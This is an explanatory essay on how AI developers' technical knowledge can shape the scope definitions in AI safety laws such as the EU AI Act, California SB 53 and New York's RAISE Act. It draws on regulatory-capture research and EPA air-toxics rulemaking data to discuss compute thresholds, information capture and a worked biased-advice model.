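# How technical expertise asymmetries let developers shape the definitions in AI law

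## How definitions decide who AI safety law covers

AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A covered company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish its plan for managing the risks, or report serious incidents to a public office. Most AI companies have none of these duties, because each law applies them only to companies whose model, size or conduct fits its definitions. The definitions that determine which products, companies or acts a law covers are called scope definitions, and changing one changes the reach of every duty that depends on it.

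California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) determines which developers it covers partly by computing power and revenue. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Three hypothetical companies show how these definitions work. The first trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has revenue of $600 million. It must publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and report both serious incidents and its assessments of the risks from in-house use. The second trains an identical model but has revenue of $400 million. It must still report serious incidents, but at release it only has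 to publish basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The third has ten times the revenue of the first, but it has no duties under these provisions, even if its model proves dangerous, because its largest training run used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The same duty could have applied to a dozen developers or to many times that number, depending on where the law set its computing threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a tally by the research group Epoch AI, which found that as of June 2025, 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers had used at least 10²⁵ operations and far fewer had passed 10²⁶. At 10²³, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models and another 126 that may have met the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. These figures are more than a year old, and the totals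 have presumably grown.

The choice of verb can also decide which companies a law covers. California's SB 53 requires a release report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own staff doesn't owe one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a similar report with the same trigger, but it also requires a filing from large developers that "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, and a large developer with an in-house model would owe that filing. SB 53's whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation" models where the rest of the law mostly refers to "frontier" ones, so a safety employee at a covered company can report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

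### Training compute and FLOP

The exponents measure training compute. A current AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs text or other data through the model in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly corrects the parameters. Each correction takes a huge number of multiplications and additions on numbers with fractional parts, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise.

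The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate the count. The first works from the design of the model. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and four more to work out the correction. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and saw 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but saw 36 trillion tokens, and comes out higher, at 1.3 × 10²³. A small model can therefore pass a gate that a larger one does not.

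The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they reached. The guidelines include a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and half of peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for about three months.

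Rule-writers like training compute as a measure because it combines model size and quantity of data into one number that a developer can estimate before training starts. But the European Commission concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For example, a system could take 10²⁴ FLOP to train and still only be able to transcribe speech. Which operations count toward the total is also disputed.

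### The laws and who can change them

Five texts draw lines of this kind or would if they took effect. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied rules to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses but not those on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

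In the United States, the states acted first. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the third such state law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its duties take effect in stages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The only federal measure is a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has been introduced and referred (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

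| Law | Main gate | Status, December 2026 | Who interprets or changes the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models; stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission issues non-binding guidelines and can adjust the threshold; the EU Court of Justice has the last word on meaning |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force; enacted 29 September 2025 | The Department of Technology recommends updates, with its first report due by 1 January 2027; the Legislature amends |
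| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services writes implementing rules and can recommend updates from 2028; the Legislature amends |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The state emergency management agency can recommend updates, with its first report due by 2029; the General Assembly amends |
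| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations; two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Introduced and sent to House committees on 23 July 2026 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them |

Courts can also interpret the state definitions, but the main penalties apply only if the attorney general sues, so a judge may not consider a disputed definition for years.

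All three state laws and the federal bill also share a definition of a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already describes the state laws as a de facto national standard. Whoever shaped California's wording, for good reasons or bad, also shaped the starting point in New York, Illinois and Congress.

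The federal bill departs from the template on company size. Its lower tier covers frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years. A heavily funded start-up with few customers would fall within that tier but would not count as "large" in any of the three states. Neither test is obviously wrong, since revenue measures who can afford to comply, while spending probably tracks more closely who is building something powerful.

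### Where a definition gets settled

Article 3(63) of the AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", but gives no test for how much generality is significant. The Commission had to apply the phrase, so it supplied a working test in its guidelines. A model meets the test if it was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test is not binding, and in exceptional cases a model that meets it may not count as general-purpose, or one that fails it may. But the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading, and a company that disagrees has to be ready to argue its case.

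A code of practice sits below the guidance and lists specific measures that a company can follow to show compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A code doesn't change which companies the law covers, but it can settle what a phrase like "assess and mitigate systemic risks" requires in practice.

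A law that refers to technical standards can adopt wording that engineers in a standards body agreed on for another purpose. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California's Department of Technology must also consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends new definitions.

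SB 53 leaves the last layer of definition to the developer. The company publishes a safety framework that states which capabilities it tests for, what it will do if it finds them, and what thresholds it has set for catastrophic risk. The law itself doesn't list test results that make a model dangerous. The company also explains how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. If it breaks its own framework, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

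This delegation is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies that "hold much of the relevant technical expertise" to design their risk management, and public bodies get the means to check their claims. The bargain is reasonable if the checking works, but it also means that regulated companies write the definitions closest to the actual danger.

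### What developers know

An expertise asymmetry is the gap between what a regulated company knows about its technology and what the people writing the rules know. In AI, the gap covers several kinds of fact, and disclosure duties work much better for some of them than for others.

Training compute is the easiest measure to obtain. Developers have exact records of it, while outsiders have to estimate it from what the company has published. In the EU, a provider whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must give the Commission a figure, but the provider chooses the method and the estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's own best judgement.

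Unreleased test results are harder for outsiders to examine. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, with redactions allowed to protect trade secrets and security. The EU demands more from a provider that seeks to exempt its model from the stricter tier despite crossing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects it to submit achieved or forecast benchmark scores and strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture and training data. This is a sensible response to the asymmetry, although the provider still compiles the evidence.

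Outsiders can see little of how an AI company uses its own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. State law exempts those summaries from public records requests. An academic who wanted to argue that "deploy" is the wrong trigger for legal duties therefore could not obtain the best evidence.

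The state laws' reporting duties don't cover the cost of compliance, though cost features heavily in arguments over scope. The Commission wanted a test that was simple to check, partly to limit the burden on the many companies that would have to apply it. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. Rule-writers who are told that a definition would be ruinously expensive usually get that estimate from a company that would have to pay.

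Developers also know what they will build next. According to a recital to the AI Act, companies can notify the Commission early because they allocate computing resources before training and so can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. This foresight is also useful in a consultation, because a company commenting on a proposed threshold knows whether its next model would cross it, while the official reading the comment generally does not.

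Governments do have access to technical expertise. The Commission took advice on its guidelines from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports enforcement. But few people understand these systems, and they change employers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services.

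### Expertise or influence

Rule-writers need some of what developers know. Without it they would set thresholds that cover transcription software, or write tests that nobody can run. But relying on that knowledge can also lead them to draw the line where it suits the company rather than where the risk is. The strong form of this is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry, by its own efforts, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can also happen less deliberately, through the volume and cost of information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

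One change in the EU guidelines shows how hard it can be to tell developers' help from their influence. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 suggested 10²² FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose AI model. The final threshold, published three months later, was 10²³, which appears to benefit any company with a model between the two numbers. The Commission explains in a footnote that the reference models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits that trained them only for research, so they were poor examples of what the Act should cover. Outsiders can check that reason, and it holds up fairly well, since seven of the eight widely used models in the final annex are at or above 10²³. The Commission does not identify there who raised the point, but if a developer did, the developer may have been right.

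A definition that developers like is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a record of what they asked for, a change that followed, and some sign that officials would otherwise have chosen a different definition. Even then, the new definition might be better. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it left them out to avoid burdening those companies. That was a judgement about who should have to take precautions, which technical knowledge can inform but not settle.

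## How better information turns into influence over a rule

A developer that knows more than the rule-writer still has to use that knowledge to change the rule. Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traced one way this happens in US federal agencies, through notice and comment. In this procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. In her account, companies can influence a rule without bribing officials or trying to overwhelm anyone.

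### Information capture, step by step

Influence over a rule starts with the agency's duty to consider comments, which courts have read as a duty to answer every significant one. In 1977 a federal appeals court threw out a food-safety rule on whitefish partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not answered an important technical comment.

Appeal courts cap the pages of a brief and even its font size, but an agency has to accept everything people send in, however long, and the sender bears none of the burden of reading it. Wagner calls this lack of any pressure to be brief "filter failure". Court doctrines make it worse. A company can generally sue only over points that it raised in detail during the comment period, so a careful lawyer raises every point the company might later sue over. Agencies write defensively too, because courts send rules back for explaining too little. Wagner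 found no case in which a court rejected a rule for being too long or too technical.

A long record burdens environmental groups more than companies. A company already has the data on its own plant and knows what the rule would cost it. An environmental group has to learn the technology first, then persuade its donors that the inspection interval for a tank seal is worth their money. As the record grows, taking part gets more expensive and harder to justify, and some groups drop out halfway through.

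Officials then have a record that comes mostly from one side, and they expect any lawsuits to come from that side too. Even an official who wants a strict rule has a deadline to meet, and conceding a technical point is quicker than fighting over it. Each concession may be small and reasonable, but together they favour whoever could afford to stay involved in the rulemaking.

Much of this influence occurs before the public sees a draft. If a final rule departs too far from the proposal, a court may make the agency take comments again, so agencies try to settle most of the content before they publish the proposal. They do this in talks with the best-informed companies, usually with no duty to keep a public record. Wagner quotes E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, who compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something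 that takes place elsewhere.

Her example is a mid-1990s EPA rule on toxic vapour from chemical storage tanks. The rule required tight lids on most tanks, and the EPA had to decide how companies should check that the seals still held. It could have required continuous monitors or regular tests with a gas detector, but it chose an annual visual inspection by a company employee. A company that finds a leak has 45 days to fix it and can give itself two 30-day extensions. The inspection records stay on site. The EPA had met industry groups at least three times about the tanks before it proposed the rule. After the proposal, 22 companies and trade associations commented on the part about tanks, compared with two public interest groups and four states or state associations. The final document, which also covered other equipment, was 223 pages long and dealt with more than a hundred disputed issues.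 It did not explain the lenient inspections or indicate that anyone had objected to them.

Wagner acknowledges that she is surmising when she suggests that the public interest groups couldn't keep up and that the agency gave way on points where industry could claim to know better. Her explanation fits the facts, but they would also fit if the agency thought a yearly check was enough. She also notes that the legal scholar Steven Croley had reviewed the idea of capture through information and found little or no support for it. Her later study of air toxics rules covers many more cases.

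Howard Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, agrees that information overload distorts rulemaking, but thinks Wagner portrays agencies and public interest lawyers as too helpless. Learner, who runs an environmental law group, points out that agencies can manage a proceeding much as trial judges do, and that their job is to protect the public rather than to umpire between the participants. Learner adds that poorer groups can concentrate on the few points that matter and find rich allies, as when makers of pollution-control equipment backed stricter mercury limits for coal plants. Company filings that once took months of legal disputes to obtain are also now free online. Online access helps less with AI, where much of the best evidence is unpublished.

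Wagner's mechanism also depends on features of US agency law that have not applied to most AI definitions so far. California's legislature had no duty to answer comments on SB 53, and no court could have struck the law down because legislators ignored one. Her points about private talks before a draft and the resources needed to keep up carry over best. Her point about litigation will matter more once agencies start writing binding AI rules, as New York's new office is due to do.

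### Jobs, threats and shared outlook

Older theories of capture start from officials' self-interest. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Sidney Shapiro, 2012) sets out the usual version, in which officials want to keep their jobs and enlarge their budgets, and many hope to work in the industry later. Regulated companies can help with all of this, partly through their influence on the legislators who fund the agency. Some administrators also weaken rules because they sincerely believe in small government.

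An industry can influence officials with threats as well as favours. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe models in which an official wants to serve the public but backs off because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

A third group of explanations concerns regulators' outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators have the same mental shortcomings as everyone else, so they make some decisions for reasons other than self-interest or considered views on policy. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* discusses agencies including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator that helped national banks enter new businesses and blocked states that tried to restrain them. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who has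 absorbed an industry's view without examining it will write the same rule as one who has examined it and agrees.

These theories imply different remedies. Banning officials from joining a regulated company for two years after they leave government may address the promise of a future job, but it does nothing about a rulemaking record that only one side had the resources to fill. The explanations are also hard to separate in AI. A policy researcher could move to a developer because of a career incentive, because they share its outlook, or simply because few other employers do the work.

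### What contacts and comments change

The private stage before a proposal is hard to study, but Susan Webb Yackee measured some of it in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*. She followed 133 interested parties through 19 rules at seven federal transport agencies, using government documents, a telephone survey of participants, and background interviews with 15 officials. Off-the-record conversations sometimes changed what the agencies proposed, and the effect remained when she controlled for more visible kinds of participation. She also found suggestive evidence that such conversations helped get some rules withdrawn.

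Yackee's explanation is that officials at this stage are short of both technical data and political intelligence, such as who will oppose a draft and how strongly. A conversation can supply both and lets a lobbyist answer an official's doubts on the spot. For all 19 rules, the agency took the extra step of publishing questions before drafting anything, so these rules may not be typical.

More studies cover the public comment period. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists research that found comments influencing rules at the Federal Reserve, the EPA, the Departments of Transportation and Labor, and the White House office that reviews regulations. The Labor Department work, which Yackee co-wrote, found a bias towards business, which took part more and had more influence. Andrew Leahey looked at individual commands rather than whole rules and reached the finding in his title,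 *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. So a good deal changes between draft and final rule, although a count of changes doesn't show who asked for them or whether they were improvements.

The number of letters alone seems to have little effect. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that about 1,000 campaigns of identical or nearly identical comments on 21 EPA proposals from 2012 to 2016 brought no substantive changes. This is compatible with Wagner's account, because a thousand copies of a letter contain no more information than one and are easy to answer.

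Whether an agency changes a rule also depends on the kind of change requested. Stuart Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that comments asking only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while substantive comments succeeded significantly less often. In a scope definition, the two are often hard to tell apart. A company that asks an agency to "clarify" that deployment excludes in-house use is requesting an exemption in the form that agencies grant most readily. A busy official might treat that request as a clarification, even though Shapiro might well have classed it as substantive.

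### Advice from an expert who wants a higher number

Officials know that companies have interests, so they can discount what companies tell them. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a standard model of advice from a biased expert. The expert knows the right answer but wants the decision-maker to choose a somewhat different one. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

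Suppose that the best compute threshold for the public lies somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP. We can place it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is 10²⁴, 1 is 10²⁸ and each step of 0.25 multiplies the compute by ten. The developer knows the best point, θ, but the regulator knows only that every point on the scale is equally likely. The regulator chooses a threshold x and wants to minimise the squared error, (x − θ)². The developer wants a threshold 0.1 above θ, which is about 2.5 times the compute, so it wants to minimise (x − θ − 0.1)². Both sides know the size of this difference.

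An exact recommendation cannot be credible. If the regulator took the developer's number at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1, the developer would add 0.2, and so on without end. A vaguer message can survive, because exaggerating it would move the threshold too far even for the developer. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with the boundary between them at a. On hearing "low", the regulator sets the middle of the lower range, a/2. On hearing "high", it sets (1 + a)/2. A developer whose true value is exactly a wants a + 0.1, and for the messages to be honest that wish must be equally far from both outcomes:

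(a + 0.1) − a/2 = (1 + a)/2 − (a + 0.1)

This gives a = 0.3, so the regulator sets either 0.15 or 0.65, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, if the right point is 0.25, the developer would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". Three honest messages are impossible with this much bias, because each range would have to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, and the three lengths would add up to more than the whole scale.

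The same arithmetic shows what the regulator's own staff would add:

| How the regulator sets the threshold | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice and no staff | 0.083 |
| Developer's advice only | 0.031 |
| Staff who can tell which half of the scale is right, no advice | 0.021 |
| The same staff plus the developer's advice | 0.015 |
| Developer sets the threshold itself | 0.010 |
| Staff who can tell which quarter is right | 0.005 |

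Developers' advice removes well over half of the error, so a regulator that refused to talk to them would do badly. But staff who knew only whether the right threshold was above or below 10²⁶ would do better on their own than uninformed staff with the best credible advice, and better still if they also listened to advice. Staff who could place the threshold within a factor of ten would no longer need advice, because within so narrow a range the developer's preference for a higher threshold would outweigh anything it could credibly add.

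The thresholds in this example are often wrong, but their average is 0.5, the same as the average of the correct thresholds. The regulator sets 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 the other seven times. Discounting the developer's advice therefore makes the regulator less accurate without favouring the developer overall. The inaccuracy also hurts the developer, which would do better if it could prove what it knows.

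### Why a tilt can last

If discounting removes the skew, a definition that persistently favours developers must have another cause. The table shows that letting the developer set the threshold could be one. A regulator with no staff would make smaller errors on average this way than by asking for advice and discounting it, but the threshold would be 0.1 too high every time. An honest official might accept that bias for the sake of accuracy. Delegating would be better than guessing until the developer wanted a threshold about 14 times too high. SB 53 does something similar when it lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A regulator whose staff could find the right order of magnitude would have no reason to hand over the decision.

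Regulators can depend on industry for more than advice. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) begins with the reforms that followed the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, while their opponents wanted government to stay out. Congress mostly took a middle course, leaving the industry's structure alone and relying on regulators with more capacity to watch it. How well that approach works depends on how well the regulators understand the industry.

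In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), McCarty models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers. The agency can't solve this by discounting the firm's claims, because it has no other source from which to learn how a different rule would work. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will take over the results and use them for its own ends. By the same logic, a state that turned a developer's voluntary tests into legal limits might find fewer tests in the next safety framework. This is a model's prediction, and there has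 been little chance to observe it in AI so far.

Fear of litigation can also create a lasting bias. An official may recognize that a company's argument is weak and still expect to spend two years defending the rule against it in court. If only one side can afford to sue, the official has a reason to decide every disputable point in that side's favor.

The developer may also choose what the rule measures. In the worked example, everyone had already agreed to measure training compute and disputed only the threshold. If companies persuade officials to use a measure that misses some of the danger, the rule will miss it too, even if staff set the threshold perfectly. The same applies to the choice of "deploy" as the trigger for a duty. This kind of influence would be the hardest to notice, because every later argument would take the measure for granted.

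### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars have too often looked at who gained from a rule and inferred who was behind it. Applied to a scope definition, their standard of proof has three steps:

1. Say what the definition would look like if it served the public interest, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could show them to be mistaken.
2. Show that the actual definition moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
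3. Show that the industry acted to bring about the move, that it intended to, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The EU's raised threshold for general-purpose AI models leaves out small research models, which looks like an improvement, so a claim of capture based on that change fails at the second step.

This test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the third step hard to prove. Sidney Shapiro would make capture easier to allege by presuming it whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour, and leaving the agency or the companies to rebut it. He reasons that most protective statutes tell agencies to protect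 the public as far as is reasonable, while companies usually want less protection. His approach works for an agency with a long record, but AI law is too young to have much of one, so the three-step test is the better tool for now.

Information capture, as Wagner describes it, can happen by accident. When it does, it fails the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent. A scope definition could therefore favour developers and harm the public without counting as capture in their sense. It would still need fixing, but new procedures or better staff would probably help more than an investigation.

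The right remedy for capture depends on how much damage it does. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a complete replacement, and "weak" when the rule still does more good than harm. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken a rule instead of using it to keep out competitors. Much writing on capture ignores these distinctions and recommends deregulation. For example, Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and gives this as one reason to rely on general law and pass few new statutes on AI. That conclusion follows if the capture is strong. But a compute threshold set 2.5 times too high would still cover the largest models, even though some others would escape, and the obvious response would be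 to lower it.

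## Environmental rules: who supplied the data on air pollution

Wagner's storage-tank rule is a single case, and it could also have an innocent explanation. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for the same pattern in 90 US standards for toxic air pollution, nearly all of those the EPA issued for large industrial plants between 1994 and 2009. Each standard covers a particular industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA has a reputation for resisting cruder kinds of capture, such as gifts and promises of jobs, so any bias towards industry in its rules would more likely come from the rulemaking process itself.

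The Clean Air Act bases these standards on what industry already achieves. For existing plants, a limit can be no looser than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of plants in the category, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30. Lawyers call this minimum the floor. The EPA can set a stricter limit if it judges one achievable after considering cost. To set any limit, it has to know what equipment the plants use and how much they emit, and the plants' owners hold much of that information.

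Wagner and her colleagues tested three hypotheses:

1. Regulated companies would dominate contacts with the agency before it published a proposal.
2. Companies would file most of the formal comments, and the changes between proposal and final rule would mostly favour them.
3. Lobbying and revision would continue after the final rule, with companies again dominant.

For each rule, law students recorded the date, type and sender of every letter, call, meeting and comment logged in the EPA's index of documents. To measure influence, they used the part of each final rule where the EPA answers the most significant comments. They noted whether each request would have weakened the rule by removing a requirement or strengthened it by adding one, and whether the EPA agreed to the request.

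### Contacts and changes at each stage

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Share of formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |
| Rules they challenged after publication without the other side | 9 | 4 |

The evidence supported the first hypothesis most clearly. Besides the 84 informal contacts, companies had another 86 exchanges per rule that arose from the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts. The EPA also started more than a third of the informal correspondence with companies, so much of this contact was the agency collecting facts it needed.

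But companies can go beyond supplying facts and draft the rule themselves. Wagner and colleagues quote several people involved in EPA rulemaking whom the political scientist Cary Coglianese had earlier interviewed. One EPA official said the agency brought companies in early to avoid writing ridiculous rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included technical data and a complete draft regulation. The company submitted it before the EPA had really begun work, and the official thought it had a tremendous impact.

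After the comment period, the EPA made an average of 13 changes per rule in response to 22 significant issues. Of these changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only paperwork or deadlines.

The evidence for the third hypothesis is mixed. The EPA revised 70 per cent of the rules at least once, and those rules averaged about five revisions each, mostly without another round of comments. But industry had only a slight lead in petitions and lawsuits. Both sides challenged another seven rules that are not in the table.

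Environmental groups had put most of their effort into a different kind of lawsuit. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, after suits that Wagner and colleagues believe came from these groups. Such suits are cheap and almost always succeed, because the court only has to decide whether the agency missed a date in the statute. The suits brought limits on toxic pollution into force sooner, but they may also have made the EPA more dependent on industry, since an agency in a hurry has less time to find its own data.

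The party in power seems to have made little difference. If anything, the EPA under President Clinton weakened rules more readily in response to industry comments than under President George W. Bush. The public paid little attention in either period, and major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules individually.

### How much the counts can prove

The EPA's summaries of comments usually don't name the sender, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening change from public interest groups. In support, they point out that rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, which are very unlikely to have asked for them. A long and complicated rule probably attracts more comments from everyone and needs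 more corrections, so the correlation is weak support. State regulators also complicate the assumption, because in a sample of 35 rules they mostly argued for more protection, but some wanted less.

The study also gave every change equal weight, so letting a plant choose how to meet an emission limit counts as one weakening change, the same as exempting a large group of plants from the limit altogether. This matters for scope definitions, where changing one phrase can have more effect than a dozen technical concessions. The coding was also unreliable in places. When a second student coded a sample of the rules, agreement on the number of strengthening changes that the EPA accepted was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Given these limitations, the figure of 83 per cent is best read as "most".

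The EPA had no duty to log the early contacts, so the true totals are presumably higher. Former employees said the agency didn't favour any group in what it recorded, and an error large enough to erase a ratio of more than a hundred to one seems unlikely.

Nobody knows what the EPA would have proposed without those contacts. The agency might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to weaken them later. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for a rule that is balanced overall. But they accept that their data can't show whether the lopsided participation made the final rules meaningfully worse. Showing that would require an independent standard for what the rules should have contained.

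### What happened in court

The Clean Air Act sets a standard of that kind. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, hears all challenges to the air toxics rules. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examines court challenges to the same 90 rules. Judges ruled on only seven of the rules, or 8 per cent. Environmental groups brought six of those seven cases and won five.

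Most of the winning arguments were about what the statute required. In 2000, the court told the EPA that it could not leave a listed pollutant without a limit just because the best plants had no equipment for controlling it. The EPA did this again for brick kilns and plywood plants. The court rejected the brick rule in 2007, and the EPA gave up defending that part of the plywood rule. The plywood rule also exempted plants that the EPA considered low-risk. Briefing papers suggest that officials knew the exemption was legally doubtful but went ahead anyway. The court held that the EPA had no authority to create it.

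These losses show that at least some of the rules were more lenient than Congress allowed. They are weaker evidence about the other 83, because environmental groups chose cases partly for their chance of winning. One of their lawyers told Wagner that the group lacked the money to challenge more rules and was not at all satisfied with the rest. The lawyer has an interest in saying so, but the rules that reached judgment resembled the others in how much industry dominated the process and how often changes weakened the draft. Environmental groups had also commented on fewer than half of the rules, which limited what they could raise in court.

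Winning in court often changed little. When Wagner checked, the EPA had fixed only one of five rules the court had sent back, and that had taken ten years. Where the court had struck a rule down completely, no federal standard applied in the meantime.

### When a boiler counts as an incinerator

One of the seven cases depended on a scope definition. The Clean Air Act regulates waste incinerators and industrial boilers under separate sections, and a unit cannot fall under both. The incinerator section applies to units of every size and requires limits on nine pollutants, including mercury, soot and sulphur dioxide. The boiler section covers a different list of pollutants, and its strict technology standards apply automatically only to plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one toxic pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. The EPA's 2004 boiler rule set numerical limits for 25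 combinations of boiler type and pollutant and required no reduction for the other 47.

Congress defined an incinerator as a unit that burns "any solid waste material from commercial or industrial establishments or the general public", with four exceptions. The EPA's *Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources and Emission Guidelines* (2005) describes how the agency narrowed this definition in steps. In 1999 the EPA proposed a detailed definition of solid waste that would separate waste from fuel. After reading the comments, it decided that the definition was unworkable. Its final rule of December 2000 instead treated a unit as an incinerator only if it burned waste without recovering energy. A factory could therefore burn its waste without falling under the incinerator rule if it used the heat to make steam.

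In its account of this history, the EPA does not credit any company or group with the new test. Nobody outside the agency had been able to comment on the test before it became final, and the EPA agreed to reconsider it after environmental groups objected. The agency invited comments in 2004, received 12 letters and kept the test in 2005.

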